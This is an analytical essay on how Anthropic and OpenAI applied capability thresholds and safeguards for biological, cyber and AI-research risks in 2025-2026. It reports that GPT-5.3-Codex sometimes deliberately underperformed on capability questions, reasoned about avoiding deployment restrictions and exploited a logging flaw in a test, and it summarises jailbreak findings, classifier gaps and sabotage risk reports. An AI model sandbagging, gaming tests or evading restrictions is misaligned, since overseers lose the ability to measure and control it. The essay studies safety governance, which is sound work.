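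Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that Anthropic held back from general release in spring 2026, comes closest to a confirmed crossing. *CB Threat Models*, notes by hugobowne, lists its CB-1 status as "likely crossed". Anthropic's wording for later models is more guarded, and the designation is still precautionary. Anthropic wrote in the Claude Opus 5 system card that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models such as Sonnet 4.6 as having CB-1 capability, and that Opus 5 was broadly more capable than they were.

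The CB-1 label changed the safeguards very little. Opus 5 received the same ASL-3 protections as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In May 2025 the new classifiers covered only biology, but by July 2026 Anthropic also had classifiers that blocked the most serious chemical-weapons content with no legitimate use.

The effect on testing was greater. Anthropic ran only automated biological tests on Opus 5, with no uplift trials or expert red-teaming, because it judged that the model did not go beyond Claude Mythos 5, its strongest released model. It also wrote that determining exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less once safeguards are in place. Anthropic now described a score of 0.80 on the virology tasks, its old rule-in line, as a benchmark of notable capability. Opus 5 exceeded that score on both tasks, which led to no further action because the safeguards were already on.

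The more consequential judgement was now whether a model had reached CB-2. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded, on mixed evidence, that Opus 4.6 had not. PhD-level experts who used the model to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus produced protocols with an average of 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided that 1.8 or more would rule out the danger. But Opus 4.6 exceeded the upper threshold on three of six computational biology tasks, and it scored 0.603 on questions about inventive biological engineering, where people with PhDs averaged 0.14.

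Anthropic then rewrote the CB-2 threshold. Until May 2026 it had applied to models that could "significantly help" capable groups, such as moderately funded teams with expert members, to develop such weapons. The new version applies to models that can "functionally substitute" for the specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier. Anthropic said the new version would better track the threat it was concerned about.

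The change in the threshold's wording may have decided whether Anthropic declared it crossed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models might give significant uplift to the relevant groups, though they did not meet the new threshold. Under the February wording, that acknowledgement would have come close to declaring a crossing. If the threshold had been crossed, Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations would have called for safeguards that even well-resourced groups could not reliably defeat, and for much stronger protection of the weights.

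There is a decent argument for the new wording, since a good search engine also significantly helps experts, and a threshold that every useful research tool crosses gives little guidance. thezvi thought it was reasonable to focus mainly on models substituting for experts, but worried about considering only that scenario. A model that made ordinary specialists much faster could be dangerous without replacing a world-leading expert. thezvi also argued more generally that developers should keep to a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because that is the purpose of committing in advance.

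For Opus 5, Anthropic relied partly on a comparison with Mythos 5. On a test of designing RNA sequences, both models scored above the 75th percentile of 57 human specialists. Anthropic then asked each model to run a 24-hour protein-design project alone. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. The three runs are some evidence that Opus 5 was less reliable on long projects, but they don't show much about where either model stood relative to the threshold.

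### OpenAI's label and the rating of o3

OpenAI also kept its biological label in place, treating GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, as High in biology. It had treated GPT-5 as High mainly to be ready for future updates, and that reason applies equally to each update.

The laboratory trial is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's designations. The models that Hong and colleagues list do not include ChatGPT agent, and GPT-5 arrived near the end of the trial. For most of the trial, o3 was among the strongest OpenAI models available. The result makes the company's disputed decision to rate o3 below High look more reasonable, since high scores on written tests did not lead to a large advantage in laboratory work.

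### Jailbreaks found after launch

In May 2025, Anthropic forecast that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days. Over the nine months to February 2026, that would be at most roughly 27 to 55 days. Anthropic reported that it knew of no such jailbreak in that time, so by its own account the safeguards had done better than expected.

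The count covers only jailbreaks that were easy to find by searching the internet. Anthropic learned of others privately, from its bug bounty and from outside testers. It had fixed all but the most recent, and limited testing suggested that most of these jailbreaks made the model less useful. But the fixes took longer than Anthropic had hoped. It had originally expected to adjust the classifiers within one to ten days in most cases. It did not publish the repair times or the number of private jailbreaks, so outsiders cannot calculate how long someone who knew of one could have used it.

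Anthropic strengthened its search for weaknesses by raising the top reward to $45,000 and starting to pay for jailbreaks that work on only some questions. The second change partly addresses Simon Willison's complaint about the original rules. Anthropic reported an average of more than 100 active participants a month. They still attack a fixed set of eight biological questions, so the results may not apply to everything an attacker would want to know.

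Government testers seem to have been more effective. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how Anthropic gave several versions of its safeguards to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, and used their findings to improve its defences. thezvi noticed in Anthropic's August 2026 report that the British institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels, and doubted that even the institute was near the limit of what was possible. If one institute can find jailbreaks better than a hundred bounty hunters, a month in which the bounty programme finds little is weak evidence that no serious jailbreak exists.

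By February 2026, Anthropic had also scaled back its use of slower classifiers to review conversations afterwards, because the results were not useful enough to act on. That may have been the right use of staff time, but it left the company with one less way to discover attacks that nobody had reported.

### Cheaper classifiers and blocked research

In their 2026 paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a classifier design that used about a fortieth of the computation of their baseline. A light classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second one that needs more computation. The second classifier reads the question and answer together, which fixes a weakness of the earlier system. The design refused 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would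 give.

The overall rate of one refusal in 2,000 could understate the rate for biologists, because ordinary users hardly ever ask about virology. If biologists produced 1% of traffic and received all the refusals, the classifiers would block one in 20 of their requests. Anthropic did not publish a refusal rate for working biologists, which would be more informative than the overall figure.

The number of exemptions gives a rough idea of demand. By February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000. A few hundred other users had exemptions, and Anthropic was willing to serve people with US security clearances without classifiers on isolated government networks. From November 2025, it granted exemptions at large organisations only to individual employees who could show a need. This leaves fewer accounts for an attacker to exploit, but it gives scientists more paperwork and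 does little for a researcher at a small laboratory with no institution to apply through.

In 2026, Anthropic loosened biology safeguards on one public model, according to The Next Web. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company also added stronger restrictions to its latest models on biological research that could also be used to make weapons. thezvi called the classifiers that accompanied Mythos 5 "draconian" and said they covered everything biological.

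A case in Ortutay's article shows how hard it can be to tell a correct refusal from a false positive. Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic counted this among its examples of misuse. Such research is dangerous whoever does it, but a legitimate scientist would also apply for a grant, and Anthropic did not name the applicant, so readers cannot tell whether the classifier stopped a would-be attacker or a virologist with a risky proposal.

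### Eleven months without biology classifiers

The most serious known failure was a gap in coverage, not a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that the company's biology classifiers had not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these safeguards, until April 2026. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

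A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking, along with the logging that would have brought suspicious conversations to a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped even the unskilled attackers in the CB-1 threat model. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job testing its models.

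Afterwards, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safety tests. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clear misuse.

This result is fairly reassuring. Contractors had no classifiers to get past, so they had less reason to disguise a dangerous question, and most of the conversations were short. But it depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed, and staff read only 92 of the conversations the model flagged. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

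The gap also changes the comparison with the jailbreak forecast. In February, Anthropic had written that if its output classifiers failed and the model answered harmful questions, it would treat the episode as somewhat like a period with a public jailbreak, though worse. While Anthropic was reporting no known public jailbreaks, tens of thousands of people could use its models without biology classifiers. The general public did not have this access, so the eleven months are not directly equivalent to a period with a public jailbreak. But an attacker might have found it easier to apply for contract work than to spend 50 hours looking for a jailbreak.

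Anthropic had regularly sent identical test prompts to its own service and those of its cloud partners to check that the classifiers worked on all of them. These tests could not reveal the problem because the company had not counted the contractor platforms among the places where misuse might happen. It has since raised its assessment of the February risk in this category from "very low" to "low".

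Contractors were also behind a second incident. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few people at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview without biology classifiers to block their requests. Nobody took model weights or customer data. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open undetected for several weeks.

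These disclosures make Anthropic's record look worse than its competitors', but the difference may only reflect how much Anthropic published. According to The Next Web, no rival had released anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI's launch documents provide evidence only about the system before release. Without a similar review of failures after release, nobody can say whether OpenAI avoided such gaps or has not found or reported them.

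### Why few known attacks prove little

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case in the report involved its Fable or Mythos models. This could mean that the stronger safeguards on those models deterred people, that fewer people were using the models, or that the more capable misuse was harder to spot. Anthropic also said that its investigators had found no evidence of private jailbreaks, but could not tell whether there were none or whether they had failed to get into the right forums.

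Very few people want to cause a pandemic, so a long period without an attack is likely whether or not the safeguards work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack in a given year is 2% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The chance of a year with no attack is then 98% without safeguards and 99.5% with them, so seeing such a year would raise the odds that the safeguards work by only about 1.5%, even though they prevent three-quarters of attacks in this example. Anthropic's threat model also assumes a project that takes months, so someone who got help from a model in 2025 might not have acted on it by the end of the period these reports cover.

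## Triggers for cyberattack and AI research, late 2025 to 2026

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this threshold but could not rule it out, reasoning already familiar from biology. Models also came close to the threshold for AI research in this period, but that threshold was much harder to test. Anthropic rewrote its rules on AI research before declaring that it had met them.

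### OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity

The rating was expected, since OpenAI had predicted when it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 that its models would soon cross the threshold. It then placed GPT-5.2-Codex just below that threshold.

In cybersecurity, High means that a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that the attackers had needed three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or stay hidden. It assigned one benchmark to each skill and set a "canary" threshold on each. A High model should pass all three, but passing them doesn't prove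 that a model is High, because the tests leave out things like active defenders and the clutter of a real network.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag puzzles (finding exploits) | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench, flaws in web applications (consistency) | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, simulated network attacks (whole operations) | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
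| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: vulnerability research | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three canaries. It scored much higher than earlier models on the Cyber Range, where it solved without hints a reverse-engineering scenario that they had solved only with hints. In two other scenarios, it exploited an unintended logging flaw in the test.

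The rest of the evidence is weaker. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of High because it was not consistent enough, but GPT-5.3-Codex beat it on the consistency benchmark by only three percentage points, or about one of the 34 challenges. The Cyber Range counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds once in 16 attempts, so it hardly measures consistency. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found a clear improvement over GPT-5.2-Codex only in network attacks. The general-purpose GPT-5.2 did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in all three of Irregular's categories, though Irregular ran the two models with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's longer multi-stage scenarios.

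GPT-5.3-Codex was probably better at hacking than its predecessors, but the published scores don't show as sharp a jump as the change of label suggests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the label sound firmer than it was when he called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). Anyone who had not read the system card would think OpenAI had confirmed that the model reached the "high" threshold.

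Still, this trigger was more orderly than the one OpenAI had used in biology. OpenAI named the skills, tied a test to each, and treated the model as High once none of the tests could rule that out. This is close to Anthropic's 2025 rule, although OpenAI's framework did not require it. OpenAI did not publish the cutoffs, so outsiders could not check how narrowly the model had passed.

### Who could use the model

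OpenAI restricted access by user more than by subject. Defenders need to find and exploit flaws to fix them, so a refusal that stops an attacker may also stop a security team. Anyone logged in could therefore use the model's advanced cyber abilities by default. People who often used it for high-risk work, such as complex exploitation or automated vulnerability research, had to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme to keep those abilities. OpenAI barred everyone, verified or not, from using the model for malware, credential theft and other harmful actions against third parties, and it sent some risky traffic to a weaker model.

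A two-stage monitor, built like the one for biology, checked for misuse. On deliberately hard examples it caught 88.8% of dangerous answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. OpenAI accepted the false alarms in order to catch more attacks, and conceded that reviewing them could delay finding a real attacker.

Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against the monitor and found six complete ones and 14 partial ones. The UK AI Security Institute developed its own in about ten hours, which got prohibited answers to 77.8% of test requests when allowed 200 tries at each. In July 2025 OpenAI had patched all seven universal attacks that the institute found against ChatGPT agent. This time it decided not to delay the release over the known jailbreaks and to fix them later.

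That is a lower standard than in biology, but there is a case for it. OpenAI was mainly worried about long campaigns, in which an attacker has to keep using the model, giving the company many chances to notice and ban the account. The argument is weaker if attackers can return under new identities, which OpenAI listed among the remaining risks.

The rating also affected OpenAI's own use of the model, because the framework could be read to require safeguards for any internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI called this wording ambiguous and said it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that can also act autonomously over long periods. It conceded that it had no robust tests of that ability, and that its internal monitoring, which reviews sessions afterwards, would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use. OpenAI may always have intended the narrower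 meaning, but it announced it only when the broader one would have required safeguards it did not have.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Two months later, in April 2026, Anthropic limited access far more tightly. It announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive security work. According to Anthropic, the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company planned to give defenders time to repair such flaws before attackers had a model that could find them.

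OpenAI had given general access and removed it from people whose behaviour looked risky, whereas Anthropic gave access only to organisations it trusted. Anthropic's stricter approach protects better against jailbreaks by strangers, because they cannot reach the model. But companies outside the programme must defend themselves without it, and Anthropic decides who gets a head start. A short list of users also does not guarantee security. That same month, a small group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor.

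Anthropic's policy still had no formal threshold for cyberattack, and the company wrote in Mythos Preview's system card that the policy had not dictated the decision to hold the model back. Anthropic found a dangerous ability in testing and responded to it, as detect-then-respond intends, but it could have released the model without breaking its rules. Its discretion led to a closed release, whereas OpenAI had allowed fairly open access under a preset trigger, which is awkward for anyone who puts great faith in thresholds. However, Mythos Preview was a much stronger model, and a cyber threshold at Anthropic might have led to the same decision.

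### Why Anthropic could not rule out automated research

Claude Opus 4 was well short of AI R&D-4, Anthropic's threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. By the time Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed that threshold. Anthropic later wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

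Scores on the automated tests were close to the maximum, so Anthropic had to rely on its staff's opinions. Heavy users of Opus 4.5 estimated that it multiplied their productivity by a median of two and a mean of more than three. Such estimates are unreliable because people tend to overstate how much AI speeds them up. Even an accurate figure would not show whether the model could do the job alone, since a tool can double someone's output and still depend on that person.

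Anthropic responded by doing part of what the threshold would have required, without deciding whether a model had crossed it. Under the policy, a model past AI R&D-4 needed an affirmative case, a written argument that identifies the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explains how the company has reduced them. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report along these lines for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

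A sabotage report assesses whether a model could use its position inside a company, where it writes code and helps run experiments, to contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had already tried the format on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic published its report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, along with its determination that the model did not cross AI R&D-4. METR (2026) thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly.

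This is a sensible way to handle a threshold that nobody can measure well, but the argument still has to show either that a model cannot carry out sabotage or that it would not try. It was becoming harder to claim that models could not. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.3-Codex 0.88 out of 1 on a set of sabotage tasks, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and found that the newer model outperformed human machine-learning practitioners. Apollo also found that it sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about its capabilities, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A developer therefore cannot rely on a low score from such a model to show that it is below a threshold.

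OpenAI found it easier to rule out its own research threshold, High capability in AI self-improvement, which it defined as the level of a strong mid-career research engineer. It concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex had not reached that level because the model did no better than its predecessors on OpenAI's internal engineering problems.

### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the Opus 4.6 report, and made written reports central. It introduced regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. It gave less weight to whether a model had crossed a particular threshold. It also ended Anthropic's commitment to stop training or withhold a model, whatever competitors did, if safeguards were not ready in time. The policy now separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended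 for the whole industry.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show which side of a threshold a model was on, so a rule with only two outcomes did not fit the evidence well. If one careful developer stopped, less careful ones would set the pace of AI development. A single company also could not meet the strongest security standards without help from governments.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, read an early draft and told Time that the change was understandable. But he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. The worry is well founded, because a fixed threshold was the main defence against a gradual increase in danger.

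The argument about imprecise tests is correct, but it does not justify dropping the promise to stop from the new policy. In 2025 Anthropic had handled the same uncertainty by treating the model as dangerous. The case for dropping the promise therefore depends mainly on the argument about competitors, and the strength of that argument depends on how much a pause by Anthropic would slow the field. The old policy had already partly addressed the problem of competitors through its exception for less careful rivals.

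After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added a statement in April that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, which is true of any company. Later that month it made a more useful change, giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The company also reported that it had met two roadmap goals by launching some ambitious research projects and completing an internal study of data retention. Goals like these are easy to check, but a company can meet them all while its models become more dangerous.

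In May, METR (2026) reviewed the first Risk Report's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate, and would probably have disagreed without outside evidence, including its own tests. It thought Anthropic's staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and noted that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

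### How fast Anthropic was improving

The threshold Anthropic eventually met concerned this kind of acceleration. Version 3.0 set it at the point where AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. This could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities grow or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities. The distinction mattered because heavy users of Opus 4.5 had already reported doubled productivity.

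Anthropic wrote in its August Risk Report that Claude produced a large majority of the code going into its production systems (Benzinga, 2026). The company believed that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and it had become less confident of this because its tests were saturating.

The private version of the report was less reassuring. It put Anthropic's central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff agreed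 that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its estimate, but it left out the most important point, that the model had plausibly crossed the threshold. Under the rule that had governed Claude Opus 4, a plausible crossing would have been enough to require action.

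METR published that review on 5 November along with a much larger study of its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, took no payment, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

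| METR's estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2×, with 1.3× or 3× also unsurprising |
| Anthropic's combined benchmark index | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index under other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Same method with all developers' models included | 1.4× |

The last row could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent gain look too large. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR had found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year.

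Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its staff had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

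Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output, as Ajeya Cotra showed with a simple calculation. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Capabilities improve through larger training runs and through better algorithms. If training runs did not grow any faster, algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. Suppose they had supplied half of the earlier progress. They would then have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

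0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2

If better algorithms had supplied two-thirds of AI progress, making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast would be enough to double the overall pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumed that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, so with fixed computing power, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Making it two to three times as fast would therefore take four to nine times as much labour (2² to 3²). Cotra raised this to about ten times because the easiest discoveries come first.

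Anthropic's staff had told METR in informal polls that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster. The two figures are surprisingly consistent, but both are rough, and METR gave the polls little weight.

### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, reported its finding in its prospectus. In an amended version, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, it filed another amendment stating that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

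The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner pointed out, the statements are compatible, since one concerned a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

According to Cotra, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI. Cotra read METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic may have reached a more cautious finding because the comparison periods differ. METR compared progress with 2024 and 2025, and if those were slow years for Anthropic, twice that pace might still be less than twice its fastest earlier pace.

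The finding goes further than the precautionary designations of 2025. Anthropic had put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because of doubts about a model it had built and tested, but now it acted on a forecast about future models. This is reasonable for a process that might accelerate itself, because a company that waited to observe the acceleration could have little time to respond. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than an inconclusive test, particularly when the company has redacted the best evidence.

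### The November delay and release hold

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he explained that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

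Neither step followed from a trigger in the way ASL-3 was meant to. The delayed model did not exist yet, so no test of it could have triggered a response. Anthropic had also given up its commitment to pause nine months earlier. Amodei did not present the delay as a consequence of the acceleration threshold, although the company had declared that threshold met in the same month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he described the measures as voluntary first steps towards legislation he wanted, including speed limits on self-improving AI.

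The evidence that met the threshold probably also persuaded Anthropic to slow down, although the policy did not require it to. Amodei had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer and that safety work needed time to keep up. METR's findings and the company's own forecasts supported the same conclusion.

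The release hold looks more like a capability-triggered safeguard. Anthropic judged its filters too weak for the models and withheld the models until the filters improved. Unlike in May 2025, it did not tie the decision to a model crossing a named threshold. Anthropic has published no standard for the filters, so outsiders cannot tell when the hold should end.

Both steps went further than Anthropic had led investors to expect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) had interpreted the October prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down unless the industry did. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

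In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland welcomed the direction but wanted AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiated an international slowdown. The group estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate is probably so low partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

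## Whether the episodes show that detecting and then responding works

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses the term "if-then commitment" for a developer's promise to have safeguards in place when a model reaches a capability threshold, or else to delay. Such a promise reduces risk only if five conditions hold, and the 2025 episodes tested some of them much harder than others.

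| What has to go right | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tests notice danger in time | Tests stopped clearing the strongest models before any known AI-assisted biological attack, but did not show that a model had crossed a threshold |
| The decision follows the tests | Anthropic chose ASL-3 for its next top model before testing it; results mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
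| Safeguards are ready | Anthropic and OpenAI had biological safeguards running at launch |
| The safeguards suffice | Universal jailbreaks became harder to find, but Anthropic's classifiers did not cover its contractors |
| The developer holds back if they do not | Untested, because both companies judged their safeguards sufficient and launched |

The approach can still work despite a failure at one of these points. A developer can get by with poor tests if it adds safeguards early enough, and weak safeguards matter little while a model cannot help an attacker much. But if a model is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate, the main protection left is the developer's willingness to withhold the model.

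### The case that the approach worked

When Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it assessed the earlier versions. It wrote that having to comply with ASL-3 had led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers, and that the standard had proved feasible to implement.

A company has obvious reasons to praise its own policy, but some of the evidence dates from before the outcome was known. In 2024 Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, quoted the company as saying that several teams, including security and red-teaming, had needed to hire many more people to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3 in time. He thought such commitments should lead developers to prepare in this way, working backwards from a threshold they expect to reach in a few years to what they have to build by then.

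Showing that the safeguards would not have existed without the policies is harder, since Grok 4 and o3 had some safeguards even though their developers had not declared that either model crossed a capability threshold. The policies probably had more effect on how early companies started and how thoroughly they tested than on whether they had filters.

Anthropic also credits its policy with influencing competitors, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Amodei describes hiring as one way this can happen. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible because AI companies compete hard for staff, but the evidence is his recollection. OpenAI and Google each justified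 their 2025 safeguards by their own test results.

Supporters also think the system is working as it should when a developer activates safeguards without proof that a model has crossed the capability threshold. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, Teran praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High without definitive evidence and called such precaution essential. Karnofsky had earlier written that a commitment can leave a "buffer" by requiring safeguards when the dangerous ability seems near.

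A simple calculation supports this view. Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability, L the harm to expect if it does and has no extra safeguards, r the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C their cost. The safeguards are worth adding when:

p > C / (r × L)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safeguards' drawbacks amount to 1 unit of harm and that the safeguards would prevent half of a 1,000-unit harm from a dangerous model. They are then worth adding if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.2%, which is too low for anyone to say they had detected danger.

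I find nothing wrong with this defence of the decisions, but it weakens them as evidence for the tests. If a suspicion of 0.2% is enough to justify safeguards, a developer could put them on every strong model without testing any. The absence of a known catastrophe is also weak evidence, since such attacks would be rare even without safeguards. Teran wrote at the time that the real test would be how the protections performed in practice.

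### The case that it did not

Critics who question detection can cite Anthropic, the first company to activate such safeguards, which has conceded that its capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Neither quick tests nor slower studies resolved the ambiguity.

Karnofsky pointed out that the ideal experiment would produce real weapons, so nobody had a realistic way to get a clear answer. This explains why the tests fell short, but it gives no reason to think they would detect a model crossing a capability threshold.

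A second complaint is that developers judged themselves. Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that breaking Anthropic's policy carried no penalty beyond damage to the company's reputation. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks they scored got zero for involving internal auditors, and that only Anthropic's described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail. They also found that better oversight was achievable, since a framework that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%.

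The best reply is that both companies reached conclusions that were inconvenient for them, and that outside scrutiny has since increased. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). California's SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. But Stelling and colleagues noted that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also encourage companies to promise less, because a vague framework is hard to violate.

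Critics also argue that the response was too small a burden to prove much. Anthropic itself described the burden of ASL-3 on its operations as reasonable. But the burden was low at launch partly because the company had already worked to reduce it. If Anthropic had still had only its unusable prototype classifiers in May 2025, it would have had to choose between delaying Claude Opus 4 and releasing it with weaker protection. I think this answers the critics, and it is probably the best argument for setting thresholds in advance. We still don't know what either company would have done if the preparation had failed.

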